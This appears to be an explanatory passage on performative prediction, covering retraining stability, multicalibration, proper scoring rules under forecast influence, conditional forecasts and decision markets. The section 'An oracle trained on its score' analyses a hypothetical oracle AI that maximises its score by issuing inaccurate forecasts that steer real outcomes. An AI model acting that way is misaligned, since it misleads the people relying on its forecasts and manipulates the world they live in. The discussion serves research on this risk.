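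Most of the classroom effects are far below the slope of 1 that several fixed points would require, which suggests that teachers cannot usually make whatever expectation they hold come true just by holding it. But the average effect can be small even if the effect is large over some range of forecasts. A forecast of a bank run might have little effect on the outcome at 10% and a large effect at 60%, and researchers cannot test this by publishing random forecasts about real banks.

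Financial models pose a similar problem. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, from whom Mendler-Dünner and colleagues borrowed their title, argued that these models act on markets like an engine rather than just recording them like a camera. His best-known example is the Black–Scholes formula, which gives a theoretical price for an option, the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. If traders set prices with the formula, prices will match it even if it was inaccurate before. But prices could also move towards a correct formula as markets become more efficient. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparable exchange where traders did not use the formula, which is hard to find once a successful formula is public.

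## Retraining a model on data its own predictions have shaped

When a model's predictions start to go wrong, engineers usually retrain it on more recent data rather than run experiments to find out how people react to it. The old model may have helped to produce that data. Repeated retraining may lead to a model that fits the data that results from its own use, or the model may keep changing with each round.

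### The distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) introduced performative prediction to machine learning and gave this problem its standard mathematical form. They write θ for a model's parameters, its adjustable numbers. The *distribution map* D assigns to each θ the distribution of data, D(θ), that appears once that model is in use. A reaction function is the simplest case, with a single forecast p in place of θ and a single probability f(p) in place of D(θ). The map also covers changes in the people a model describes, as when loan applicants close a credit line to look safer.

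The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ).

A model θ is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would better fit data from D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying θ, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

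These can be different models. The paper's example is a biased coin, but pupils taking an exam work equally well. Suppose the model forecasts a probability of passing of 0.5 + θ for pupils who did well last year and 0.5 − θ for the others. A higher forecast makes a pupil more likely to pass, so the first group actually passes with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ and the second with probability 0.3 − 0.2θ.

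| Model | θ | Forecast for the stronger pupils | Their actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The stable model predicts both groups' chances exactly. The optimal model overstates the stronger pupils' chances by almost seven percentage points and understates the other pupils' chances by the same amount, yet its average error on individual results is lower. This is because its exaggerated forecasts push the pupils' real chances further from 50%, which makes their results easier to predict.

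### When retraining settles down

In each round of retraining, engineers fit the best model to the data that the previous model produced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that this leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The *sensitivity*, ε, is the most that the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The paper measures this shift by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other if both were piles of soil. The *smoothness*, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. The *strong convexity*, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. When the loss curves sharply, small changes in the data move its minimum only slightly.

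If two models differ by one unit, the models fitted to the data they give rise to differ by at most εβ/γ. When that ratio is below 1, each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable one.

For a single probability with squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, which means the reaction function's slope must stay between −1 and 1. The bridge appeal, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, has a slope of 0.5. A traffic forecast whose readers overreact might have f(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p, cut off at 0 and 1, with a slope of −1.2.

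| Round | Bridge appeal, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p | Overreacting drivers, f(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.572 |
| 3 | 0.550 | 0.414 |
| 4 | 0.575 | 0.604 |
| 13 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.600 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.600 | 0 |

The bridge forecast approaches 0.6, as before. The traffic forecast starts only 0.05 away from its fixed point of 0.5, but the distance grows by a fifth each round until the forecast reaches 0 or 1. It then alternates between the two and is completely wrong every time, because a forecast of 0 guarantees a jam and a forecast of 1 prevents one.

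Smaller corrections would work here. If the forecaster moves only halfway to the new figure each time, the forecast goes from 0.55 to 0.495 and then to 0.5005. Smaller corrections do not help when a strong reaction is self-fulfilling. In the bank run example, they only slow the forecast's drift away from the unstable fixed point.

Retraining can fail if any part of the condition is missing. Suppose a parameter can be anything from −1 to 1, the outcome is a small multiple of the parameter, and the loss is the outcome times the parameter. This loss has no curvature, so the best fit is always at one end of the range. Unless the parameter starts at exactly 0, retraining moves it back and forth between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the reaction is.

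When the condition holds, the stable model is also a reasonable substitute for the optimal one, because the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. If the data react only weakly to the model, there is therefore little to gain from looking for the optimum.

Researchers have since extended the convergence result to noisy samples, populations that adapt slowly, and competing companies. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also describe a version for generative models trained partly on their own output, where retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough. Nearly all of these results require a similar limit on the strength of the reaction.

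For several years it was unclear whether a better algorithm could find stable models beyond that limit. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that in general one probably cannot. Once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by deviating alone, and computer scientists do not expect any efficient method for finding one. The result holds even when the loss is squared error and the data react linearly to the model.

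This applies to the worst case in models with many parameters. A forecaster predicting a single probability can find a fixed point by trying a value, checking whether the outcome is higher or lower, and halving the interval each time. Anagnostides and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for ratios barely above 1. Engineers could instead restore the condition by adding a penalty for large parameters, which increases γ, but the penalty may remove the desirable stable models.

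### Simulated borrowers and real ones

The first test was a simulation of credit scoring. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict default from a public dataset's records of 18,357 borrowers, 45% of whom had defaulted. They assumed that applicants would alter three of the ten recorded features to look safer: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they had. The alterations did not change who defaulted. A larger ε made the features easier to alter, so applicants altered them more.

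Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when it was large. The four values tested ranged from 0.01 to 1,000, and the theorem guaranteed convergence only for the smallest. In a simplified version with two features, retraining still converged at ε = 25, to a model close to the optimum, but oscillated at ε = 100. So on a particular dataset, retraining can converge at values of ε far above those the theorem covers, even though no stronger guarantee is possible in general. The experiment used real borrowers' records but simulated their reactions, so it tests the mathematics, not how people respond to a bank.

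Most later experiments have the same design. Kehrenberg and colleagues, who surveyed the field, know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of real models. Such a record would cover only the models somebody had tried and would be useless for a model with a different structure. Collecting it could also be expensive, unethical or slow. Borrowers may need years to change their finances and apply again, and a bank cannot see whether an applicant has become safer until the loan falls due.

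Some studies with real data come closer, in settings where a prediction affects a person's outcome but does not change the recorded features. For example, a pupil's past grades stay the same whatever help the school provides after seeing the prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the datasets from these studies are not public.

The lack of real deployments matters for the theory too, because repeated retraining needs a large sample in every round, which is easy to get only in a simulation. A lender who has to wait years for each new sample may never reach the stable model, even if ε is small enough, and the survey reports no known solution. A company can choose how often to release updates, though. Releasing after every new data point works well when the reaction is weak, but collecting many points between releases works better when it is strong. Fybish and Susnjak suggest that practitioners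 start with a rougher assessment that compares how far a model could change its surroundings with how serious the change would be.

### Calibration without a smooth reaction

If a school helps every pupil whose predicted risk of dropping out is above a threshold, the convergence condition is not met, because the actual chance of dropping out jumps at that threshold. The forecaster in Perdomo's proof, which learns to pass a set of statistical tests, still works when there are such jumps.

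His standard of validity is *performative multicalibration*. Ordinary calibration requires that an event happen 30% of the time when the forecast is 30%. Multicalibration requires this within many groups as well, such as girls, or pupils from one district. Formally, each test is a function c(x, p) of a person's features x and the forecast p, and the forecaster has to ensure that

|average of c(x, p)(y − p)| ≤ a small error

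for every test in a chosen collection, where y is the outcome that follows the forecast. If c is 1 for girls and 0 for everyone else, for example, the test checks whether forecasts for girls are too high or too low on average.

The method uses ideas from an older problem, online prediction, in which a forecaster repeatedly faces an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome and may choose the most harmful one. Algorithms for this problem keep the forecaster's average error on every test small in the long run, whatever the opponent does. People who react to a forecast can do no more harm than such an opponent, so the same algorithms work for them, which is why Perdomo doesn't need to assume smoothness.

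For each possible new forecast p, one of these algorithms adds up the errors (outcome minus forecast) from past cases, giving more weight to cases in which the person resembled the present one and the forecast was close to p. If the total is positive at p = 1, the algorithm predicts 1, and if it is negative at p = 0, it predicts 0. Otherwise it predicts a value of p at which the total is zero.

After n rounds, the forecaster has n prediction rules. The final predictor picks one of them at random each time it makes a forecast. Its error on the tests shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so quadrupling the number of observations halves the error. No method can improve on that rate in general, because estimating the bias of an ordinary coin is just as slow.

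For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a predictor that passes the right tests is also approximately stable. This is consistent with the finding that stable models are hard to compute, because the two results concern different problems. Perdomo allows the predictor to be a random mixture of rules that need not belong to the family of models it is compared with. He also assumes that forecasts affect only outcomes, and that each person's outcome depends only on that person's forecast. Traffic does not fit the second assumption, because a driver's journey depends on the forecasts other drivers read.

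### A calibrated predictor with the worst error

Perdomo then constructs a case in which passing the tests is worth very little. There are no features, and an event follows a forecast p with probability

g(p) = p + 0.01 if p ≤ 0.5, and  
g(p) = p − 0.01 if p > 0.5.

No single forecast is exactly right, because g jumps at 0.5. But the forecaster can toss a fair coin to choose between announcing 0.5 and announcing a slightly higher number, such as 0.50001. The event then happens 51% of the time after the first announcement and about 49% of the time after the second, so the average outcome equals the average forecast.

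This predictor comes arbitrarily close to passing every test that varies continuously with the forecast, because such a test must treat 0.5 and 0.50001 almost alike. A test that distinguished the two forecasts would show that each is wrong by 0.01. The theorem therefore covers only continuous tests, although the paper's introduction refers to all bounded tests.

The trouble appears when one compares the predictor's squared error with what other forecasts would have achieved:

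| Forecast | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Every forecast in the table is within 0.01 of the truth, but the forecasts differ in how uncertain they leave the event. A forecast of 0 or 1 makes the event almost predictable, while the calibrated predictor keeps it as uncertain as a coin toss and so has the highest performative risk possible here. The predictor's own data would not reveal this, because it looks like an accurate forecaster of an event that would be random anyway.

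Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer the data as well as forecast accurately. That follows if the aim is a low squared error, but squared error doesn't measure whether the outcome is good or bad. If the event in the table is a bank run, a forecast of 1 ruins the bank 99 times in 100 and a forecast of 0 almost always saves it, yet both have the same performative risk. Anyone who cares which of these happens needs a loss that includes the outcome itself, and Perdomo suggests rethinking the goals that a loss expresses. For someone who only wants to know how likely a run is, it is not obvious that the calibrated predictor has failed.

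### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of achieving a low performative risk. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement. Then

PR(θ) = (error of θ on data from D(φ)) + (error of θ on data from D(θ) − error of θ on data from D(φ)).

Reducing the first part is *learning*, or fitting the model to the world as it is, and reducing the second is *steering*, or changing the world so that the new model has a smaller error.

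The bridge appeal shows how learning and steering can favor different forecasts. The stable forecast is 0.6, with an expected squared error of 0.24. Under present conditions, four appeals in ten fail, so announcing 1 would have an expected error of 0.4, which is much worse by the standard of learning. But announcing 1 also raises the chance of success to 0.8. Steering therefore contributes −0.2 and brings the expected error down to 0.2, which is lower than for the accurate forecast. Announcing 1 is performatively optimal, although it overstates the chance of success by 20 percentage points.

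Each round of ordinary retraining treats the latest data as fixed and fits them as well as possible, so any steering is a side effect. To find the optimum, a company has to compare models by their error after deployment. It can make small changes to its model and keep those that reduce this error, or try very different models when small changes might stop short of the best one. Either way, it selects models partly for their effect on people. A video platform that minimises its performative risk may end up with viewers whose tastes are easier to predict.

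Stability is also easier to test than optimality. To test whether a model is stable, engineers collect data while it is in use, fit a new model to those data and check whether the new model does any better on them. Whether a model is optimal depends on the data that every other model would have produced, which nobody has seen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never give a reason to change it.

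Stability is therefore the closer of the two to accurate description, but a stable model is only the best fit within its own family of models. If that family is too simple, even the best fit may be poor. In the pupils' example, the formula happened to match the real pattern. If the model instead had to give every pupil the same forecast, and the two groups were equally large, it would settle at 0.5 and stay there however often the school retrained it.

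A model that fits its current users well may still predict other people badly. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app whose developers use data from existing users to predict the behavior of all potential users. In the worst case, existing users act as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks most accurate on the sample when it is most wrong about the population. The paper proves bounds on this error and illustrates them with real data on job training that officials assigned with the help of predictions. It finds a basic trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, although retraining on data that earlier predictions have distorted can sometimes improve the bounds.

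## Scoring a forecaster who can affect the outcome

People who buy forecasts often pay for accuracy. A newspaper can give its forecaster a bonus that shrinks as the errors grow, and engineers do something similar when they adjust a model to lower its average error. For events that the forecast doesn't affect, such as the weather, a well-chosen formula makes honest reporting the most profitable. If the forecast does affect the event, the same formula can reward a false report, because the forecaster can also earn more by influencing the outcome.

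### Why honesty pays when the report has no effect

A scoring rule determines a forecaster's pay from the announced probability p and what then happens. The rule is *proper* if forecasters can never expect to earn more by announcing a probability other than the one they believe. It is *strictly proper* if they always expect to earn less by doing so.

The squared-error rule, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, charges the forecaster (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects to pay

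q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a penalty of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so an honest report minimizes the expected penalty. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.22 for reporting 0.8 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9.

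The logarithmic rule gives a score of ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The score is negative unless the forecaster was certain and right, in which case it is zero. The expected score, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), has the slope q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. A forecaster who was certain and wrong scores ln 0, which is minus infinity.

Some reasonable-looking scoring formulas are not proper. If the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 1), a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 and announces p expects a penalty of 0.7 − 0.4p, which is smallest when p is 1.

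The proofs that the squared-error and logarithmic rules reward honest forecasts treat q as fixed. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) that John McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper on scoring. Most later work leaves it unstated.

### When the report moves the event

If the event responds to the forecast, q becomes f(p), and the expected squared error is

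(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

A forecaster's expected penalty has two parts. One measures how inaccurate the report is, and the other measures how hard the event is to predict. An event is hardest to predict when its probability is one half. A forecaster who can affect the outcome controls both parts, and can therefore lower the penalty by reporting more accurately or by making the event more predictable.

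Suppose that f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p, which has its only fixed point at 0.6. Multiplying out the expected error gives

0.5p² − 0.65p + 0.45,

which is lowest at p = 0.65. The true probability is then 0.6125, so the best report is almost four percentage points too high. In the bridge appeal, where f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the p² terms cancel and leave 0.3 − 0.1p, which is why announcing 1 was performatively optimal there. The strength of the reaction has turned a proper rule into something like the improper one above, which always rewards exaggeration.

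| Reaction function | Report | True probability | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 + 0.25p | 0.60 | 0.6000 | 0 | 0.24000 | 0.24000 |
| | 0.65 | 0.6125 | 0.00141 | 0.23734 | 0.23875 |
| | 0.70 | 0.6250 | 0.00563 | 0.23438 | 0.24000 |
| 0.3 + 0.5p | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

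The penalty for a slightly dishonest report is small because the inaccuracy is squared. With the weaker reaction, moving the report from 0.60 to 0.61 adds about 0.00006 to the inaccuracy and takes about 0.0005 off the unpredictability, so the reduction is nine times the increase.

If the forecast is self-defeating, the forecaster shifts the report in the other direction. For the traffic jam with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the best report is 0.575, below the fixed point of 0.6. The lower forecast draws a few more drivers onto the road and makes a jam slightly more likely.

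### Why no strictly proper rule avoids this

Let G(q) be the expected score of a forecaster who believes q and says so. With squared error, counted as a negative score, G(q) = −q(1 − q), a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at one half. A 2007 theorem by Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery shows that every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex curve of this kind, one that bends upwards everywhere. Someone who announces p when the truth is q receives the height at q of the line that touches the curve at p:

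S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of the event's probability. Each tangent line to this curve gives the expected score for always reporting the probability at which it touches the curve. The curve lies above its tangent lines everywhere else, so honest reporting gets the highest expected score. But a strictly convex curve can't be flat, so an honest forecaster expects a higher score at some probabilities than at others. The convexity that rewards honest weather forecasts therefore also gives the forecaster a reason to prefer some states of the world.

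The slope G′(p) is the forecaster's stake in the event, which is their score if it happens minus their score if it doesn't. With squared error, the stake is 2p − 1. A forecaster who has announced 0.6 therefore scores 0.2 higher if the event happens, which gives them a reason to make it happen.

Oesterheld and colleagues use the shape of G to prove that every strictly proper rule fails for some reaction. They choose any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, such as 0.6, and start with a reaction that makes every forecast come exactly true. Because G is not flat, some other forecast scores higher than a forecast of 0.6. They then weaken the reaction very slightly, so that 0.6 becomes the only fixed point. The other forecast is now slightly wrong, but its score changes only slightly, so it still scores higher.

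Under squared error, a forecaster who affects the outcome can get a much lower expected error from an inaccurate forecast than from an accurate one. For example, if announcing p makes the true probability f(p) = 0.6 + 0.99(p − 0.6), then announcing 0.6 is perfectly accurate and has an expected error of 0.24. Announcing 1 is slightly inaccurate, because it makes the true probability 0.996, but it cuts the expected error to 0.004.

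Such failures are the normal case. At a best report between 0 and 1, a small change in the report must bring no net gain, which requires

G″(p)(p − f(p)) = f′(p)G′(p).

The left side is the marginal loss in score from inaccuracy, and the right side is the marginal gain from steering. At a fixed point the left side is zero, so the right side must be zero too. Either the event doesn't react to small changes in the forecast, or the forecaster has no stake in whether it happens, which for squared error is true only at a forecast of one half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from any of a broad class of distributions, the probability that either condition holds at a fixed point is zero. The result excludes reports of exactly 0 or 1. A forecaster can honestly report 1 and get the maximum score if that report makes the event certain.

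### How large the errors are

For squared error, the condition above becomes

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½).

Under squared error, the error in the report is the slope of the reaction multiplied by the report's distance from one half. If the slope never exceeds 0.1 in size, the report is off by at most 5 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that the error is at most the strength of the reaction times the size of the stake, divided by how sharply G curves. For the logarithmic rule, the limit is about 0.22 times the slope, less than half the limit for squared error.

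| Reaction function (fixed point 0.6) | Best report, squared error | True probability | Best report, logarithmic | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 + 0.25p | 0.65 | 0.613 | 0.646 | 0.611 |
| 0.3 + 0.5p | 1 | 0.8 | 0.824 | 0.712 |
| 0.9 − 0.5p | 0.575 | 0.613 | 0.575 | 0.612 |

The rules differ most when the reaction is strong. Announcing a probability of 1 would carry an infinite expected penalty under the logarithmic rule, because one appeal in five would still fail.

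A report can also be nearly accurate yet far from the fixed point. If the slope never exceeds some L below 1, the distance to the fixed point is at most the error divided by 1 − L. This bound becomes useless as L approaches 1. In the example with a slope of 0.99, a forecast of 1 is off by less than half a percentage point when announced, but it is 40 points from the only self-consistent forecast.

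Oesterheld and colleagues simulated straight-line reactions to forecasts to see how often large errors occur. With two outcomes, the largest error equalled the theoretical limit for slopes up to one half. Under squared-error scoring, the error is largest when the slope is one half and the fixed point is just above 0.5. The best-scoring report is then 1, while the true probability is about 0.75. For steeper slopes the largest error shrinks, because the true probability moves closer to whatever the forecaster reports.

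They also generated 1,000 random reactions with five possible outcomes and found the best report under squared error for 948 of them. The average distance between the report and the true probabilities was 0.10, and the median was 0.076. This is the straight-line distance between two lists of five probabilities, so overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7 gives a distance of about 0.10. The error correlated more strongly with the location of the fixed point (0.41) than with the strength of the reaction (0.31), and it tended to be larger when the fixed point was far from equal probabilities for all five outcomes.

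These figures describe randomly generated worlds, not newspapers or markets. The errors will be smaller if real reactions are mostly weak. With a slope of 0.1 and a fixed point of 0.6, the best report under squared error is 0.6125 and the true probability is 0.601. If the fixed point is 0.9 instead, the best report is 0.95 and the true probability is 0.905. A weak reaction can therefore still produce a noticeable error when the event is likely.

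### Rules that keep reports close to the truth

The general limit on the error implies that a sponsor can keep the error small by choosing a rule whose curvature is always large compared with the stake. An exponential curve, G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, does this. Its curvature is K times its stake of e^(Kp), so the error at the best report is at most the slope of the reaction divided by K. In the bridge appeal, K = 50 moves the best report from 1 to 0.62, where the true probability is 0.61. With two outcomes, a sponsor who knows a limit on the slope can make the error as small as desired by raising K.

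But with K = 50, the penalty for a given mistake is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as large when the true chance is 0.7 as when it is 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has such an imbalance, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. A model trained on such a rule might learn to predict well in one range of probabilities and badly in another.

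With three or more outcomes, this remedy fails. Whatever proper rule the sponsor chooses, some reaction of a given strength makes the best report wrong by at least a certain amount. For three outcomes, G is a curved surface above a triangle of possible forecasts, and honest reports would earn the same everywhere along a contour of that surface. The proof constructs a reaction in which moving the report along a contour shifts the true probabilities towards forecasts that earn more. With two outcomes, there is no contour to move along.

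The unavoidable error may be small. For weak reactions, it is only about 1.3% of the reaction's strength in the proof. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect scoring rule for three outcomes, but an imperfect rule might still keep errors tolerable in practice.

### Paying for accuracy alone

Since the trouble comes from f(p)(1 − f(p)), a sponsor could try to remove that part from the bill. Boeken and colleagues show how to do this when the same forecast produces several outcomes. Suppose the bridge forecaster announces p for n towns whose appeals all respond in the same way, and a share r of them succeed. The sponsor charges

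(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in r, so the average charge is exactly (p − f(p))². The best report is therefore the fixed point, 0.6. Two towns are enough to make the method valid, although a single charge may be far off and can even be negative. The impossibility theorem does not apply because the charge depends on several outcomes together. The method does not work for a bank that can fail only once, and if there are several fixed points, it scores them all equally.

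Another option is to punish false reports directly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an auditor who is more likely to catch a forecaster the further the report is from the true probability before publication. When the event drifts towards the forecast in a straight line, that earlier probability is also the fixed point. Suppose it is 0.6, the slope is 0.25 and the chance of being caught is the square of the misstatement. With squared error and a fine of c, the best report is

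0.6 + 0.05/(1 + 2c).

Without a fine this is 0.65, as before. A fine of 1, the largest possible squared error, lowers it to 0.617, and a fine of 10 lowers it to 0.602. No fine brings it to exactly 0.6, because tiny misstatements are almost never caught and even the smallest gains something from steering. Chan proves that this holds for every strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike, unless the true probability is 0, ½ or 1.

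Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed salary and relying on the audit alone. A constant payment is not a strictly proper scoring rule, but it gives the forecaster no stake in the event, so its only incentive is to avoid a fine. The weakness is that the auditor must know something about the true probability to recognise a false report. Chan also doubts that anyone could impose such a fine on an algorithm.

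His definition of honesty causes a further problem when announcing a forecast does not always move the event's probability towards it. Chan also considers elections in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home and brings the race closer to even. If the favourite's chance is 0.9 beforehand, announcing 0.9 lowers it to 0.644 under his formula. A salaried forecaster under audit would still announce 0.9, misleading readers by about 26 percentage points. The self-consistent forecast is about 0.78.

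### Two bank forecasts with the same score

Suppose a sponsor manages to restrict the forecaster to fixed points, where the expected squared error is p(1 − p). For the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, this error is 0.09 at 10%, 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 90%. The forecaster would avoid 60% and have no preference between 10% and 90%, although a run is nine times as likely after a forecast of 90%. If the highest fixed point were 95% instead of 90%, its expected error would be 0.0475, and the forecaster would choose that forecast, making a run 95% likely.

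Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point between two others always earns less than at least one of them. Rules that treat the two outcomes alike favour the fixed point furthest from 50%, but other rules can favour one outcome. The exponential rule that keeps reports nearly honest rewards high probabilities, so it leads to a forecast near 90% for this bank, while its mirror image leads to one near 10%. A sponsor's choice of rule would therefore affect what happens to the bank, even if the sponsor considered only accuracy.

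A forecaster who is not restricted to fixed points is no longer indifferent. Under squared error, the best report is 100%, which makes the probability of a run 94.6% and the expected error 0.054. The best report at the low end is about 3%, with an expected error of 0.078. The difference comes from the particular shape of this reaction function.

### An oracle trained on its score

Developers already use proper scoring rules to train AI systems. The usual loss for training a language model to predict text is the logarithmic rule with its sign reversed. Oesterheld and colleagues consider an oracle AI that chooses its answers to maximise such a score and can accurately predict how people will respond. It would choose answers partly for their effects on the world, even though its developers had asked only for accurate forecasts.

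Oesterheld and colleagues suggest limiting forecasts to cases with a single, desirable fixed point. This works only if the oracle reports fixed points. An oracle that maximises its score may report a different forecast even when there is only one fixed point, as it would with the slope of 0.99.

Checking the oracle's record would expose such misstatements, but only after many forecasts. If the oracle announces a 65% probability for events that happen 61.25% of the time, a checker needs about 1,300 such forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

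These results describe a forecaster that knows f and picks the report with the best expected score, taking into account how the report affects the outcome. They don't show that training on a proper score produces such a forecaster. Some training methods reward influencing the outcome, but others, such as ordinary retraining, do not. A model may also learn to optimize something other than the score it was trained on.

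A forecaster who does maximise the score also needs to know the reaction fairly well to gain from steering. With f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p, announcing 0.65 instead of 0.6 lowers the expected squared error by only 0.00125. If nobody reads the forecast and the true probability stays at 0.6, announcing 0.65 raises the expected squared error by 0.0025, twice the hoped-for gain. Uncertainty about the readers weakens the incentive to steer but doesn't remove it. A forecaster who thinks there is an even chance that nobody is reading does best by announcing about 0.617.

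## Changing the question or the contest so that influence does not pay

No strictly proper scoring rule can always keep a forecaster from steering the outcome, so sponsors may prefer to change the question, make forecasters compete, or score only the forecasts that nobody reads. Each approach works under certain conditions, some of which are hard to meet.

### Forecasting each response separately

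Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which officials order social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above one half. There are always few cases with distancing and always many without it. No forecast can be correct, because a forecast above one half makes the true probability zero and any other forecast makes it one.

The forecaster can avoid this by saying what will happen under each response: many cases without distancing, few with it. The officials read the forecast and order distancing, and there are few cases. Both parts of the forecast are true, and both would have been true if the officials had decided differently.

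Boeken and colleagues call an outcome Y, given a response A, *forecast-invariant* if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where F is the published forecast. In words, once we know how people responded, it makes no difference which forecast they read. The forecast may still affect the outcome, but only by affecting the response. P(Y | A) is then the only correct forecast, and the forecaster does not have to search for a fixed point.

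Climate scientists already make conditional forecasts. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's temperature forecasts as an example of forecasts that influence policy. The panel publishes separate projections for different levels of emissions, so a government that cuts emissions in response does not make the projections wrong.

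Forecast invariance fails if the forecast affects the outcome in some other way. People who read "many cases without distancing" may stay at home even if the officials do nothing. If announcing a probability p for that branch makes the true probability 1 − 0.3p, the forecaster again needs a fixed point, which is about 0.77 instead of 1. The forecaster could add people's voluntary behaviour to the list of conditions, but the list may become very long.

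A hidden common cause can also break invariance. Suppose officials order distancing when either the forecast or a confidential hospital report looks bad. If they order it after a mild forecast, the hospital report must have been bad, so more cases are likely. The expected number of cases with distancing therefore depends on the forecast, even though the forecast affects cases only through the officials' decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that knowing only which variables affect which is not enough to be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists, unless that structure guarantees forecast invariance.

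Conditional forecasts also leave some questions unanswered. A hospital manager deciding how many beds to prepare has to predict what the officials will do, and publishing that prediction could change their decision. Boeken and colleagues mention another approach from Covid-19 forecasting, predicting only a short time ahead, before new measures can have much effect.

### Lying about the option nobody will choose

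A sponsor can check a conditional forecast only for the response that actually happens. In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Othman and Sandholm showed how a forecaster can exploit this. In a concrete version of their example, a health authority can promote a vaccine through mobile clinics, which have a 50% chance of reaching the target, or leaflets, which have a 25% chance. It will choose the option with the higher forecast and charge the forecaster the squared error of that forecast.

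An honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.25, because the authority chooses the clinics, which have a 50% chance of success. If the forecaster instead gives the clinics a 20% chance and reports the leaflets' true chance of 25%, the authority chooses the leaflets and halves its chance of success. The forecaster's expected penalty falls to 0.1875, and nobody finds out that the forecast for the clinics was false, because the authority never tries them.

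Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when a single forecaster advises someone who always picks the option that looks best. If the authority runs campaigns in many towns, it can charge for inaccuracy alone, with the correction for chance variation. The forecaster then neither gains nor loses by lying about the clinics.

A related problem affects *decision markets*, in which experts take turns revising a forecast for each possible action and the sponsor pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% for A and 80% for B.

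If the expert reports this, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the forecast for B was already right. If the expert falsely lowers B's figure to below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert earns a reward for correcting A's figure. Under squared error, that reward averages 0.01. Here the expert prefers the developer the market was wrong about, whether or not that developer is the more predictable one.

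### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues solve this problem by giving every action some chance of happening and dividing the score by that chance. Suppose the health authority chooses the campaign with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. If action a has probability d and an expected squared error of e, it contributes

d × (e/d) = e

to the expected charge. The probability cancels, so the forecaster expects to pay the sum of the errors for both campaigns, whichever one the authority is more likely to choose. An honest forecaster expects to pay 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. Giving the clinics a 20% chance adds 0.09 to this and no longer saves anything.

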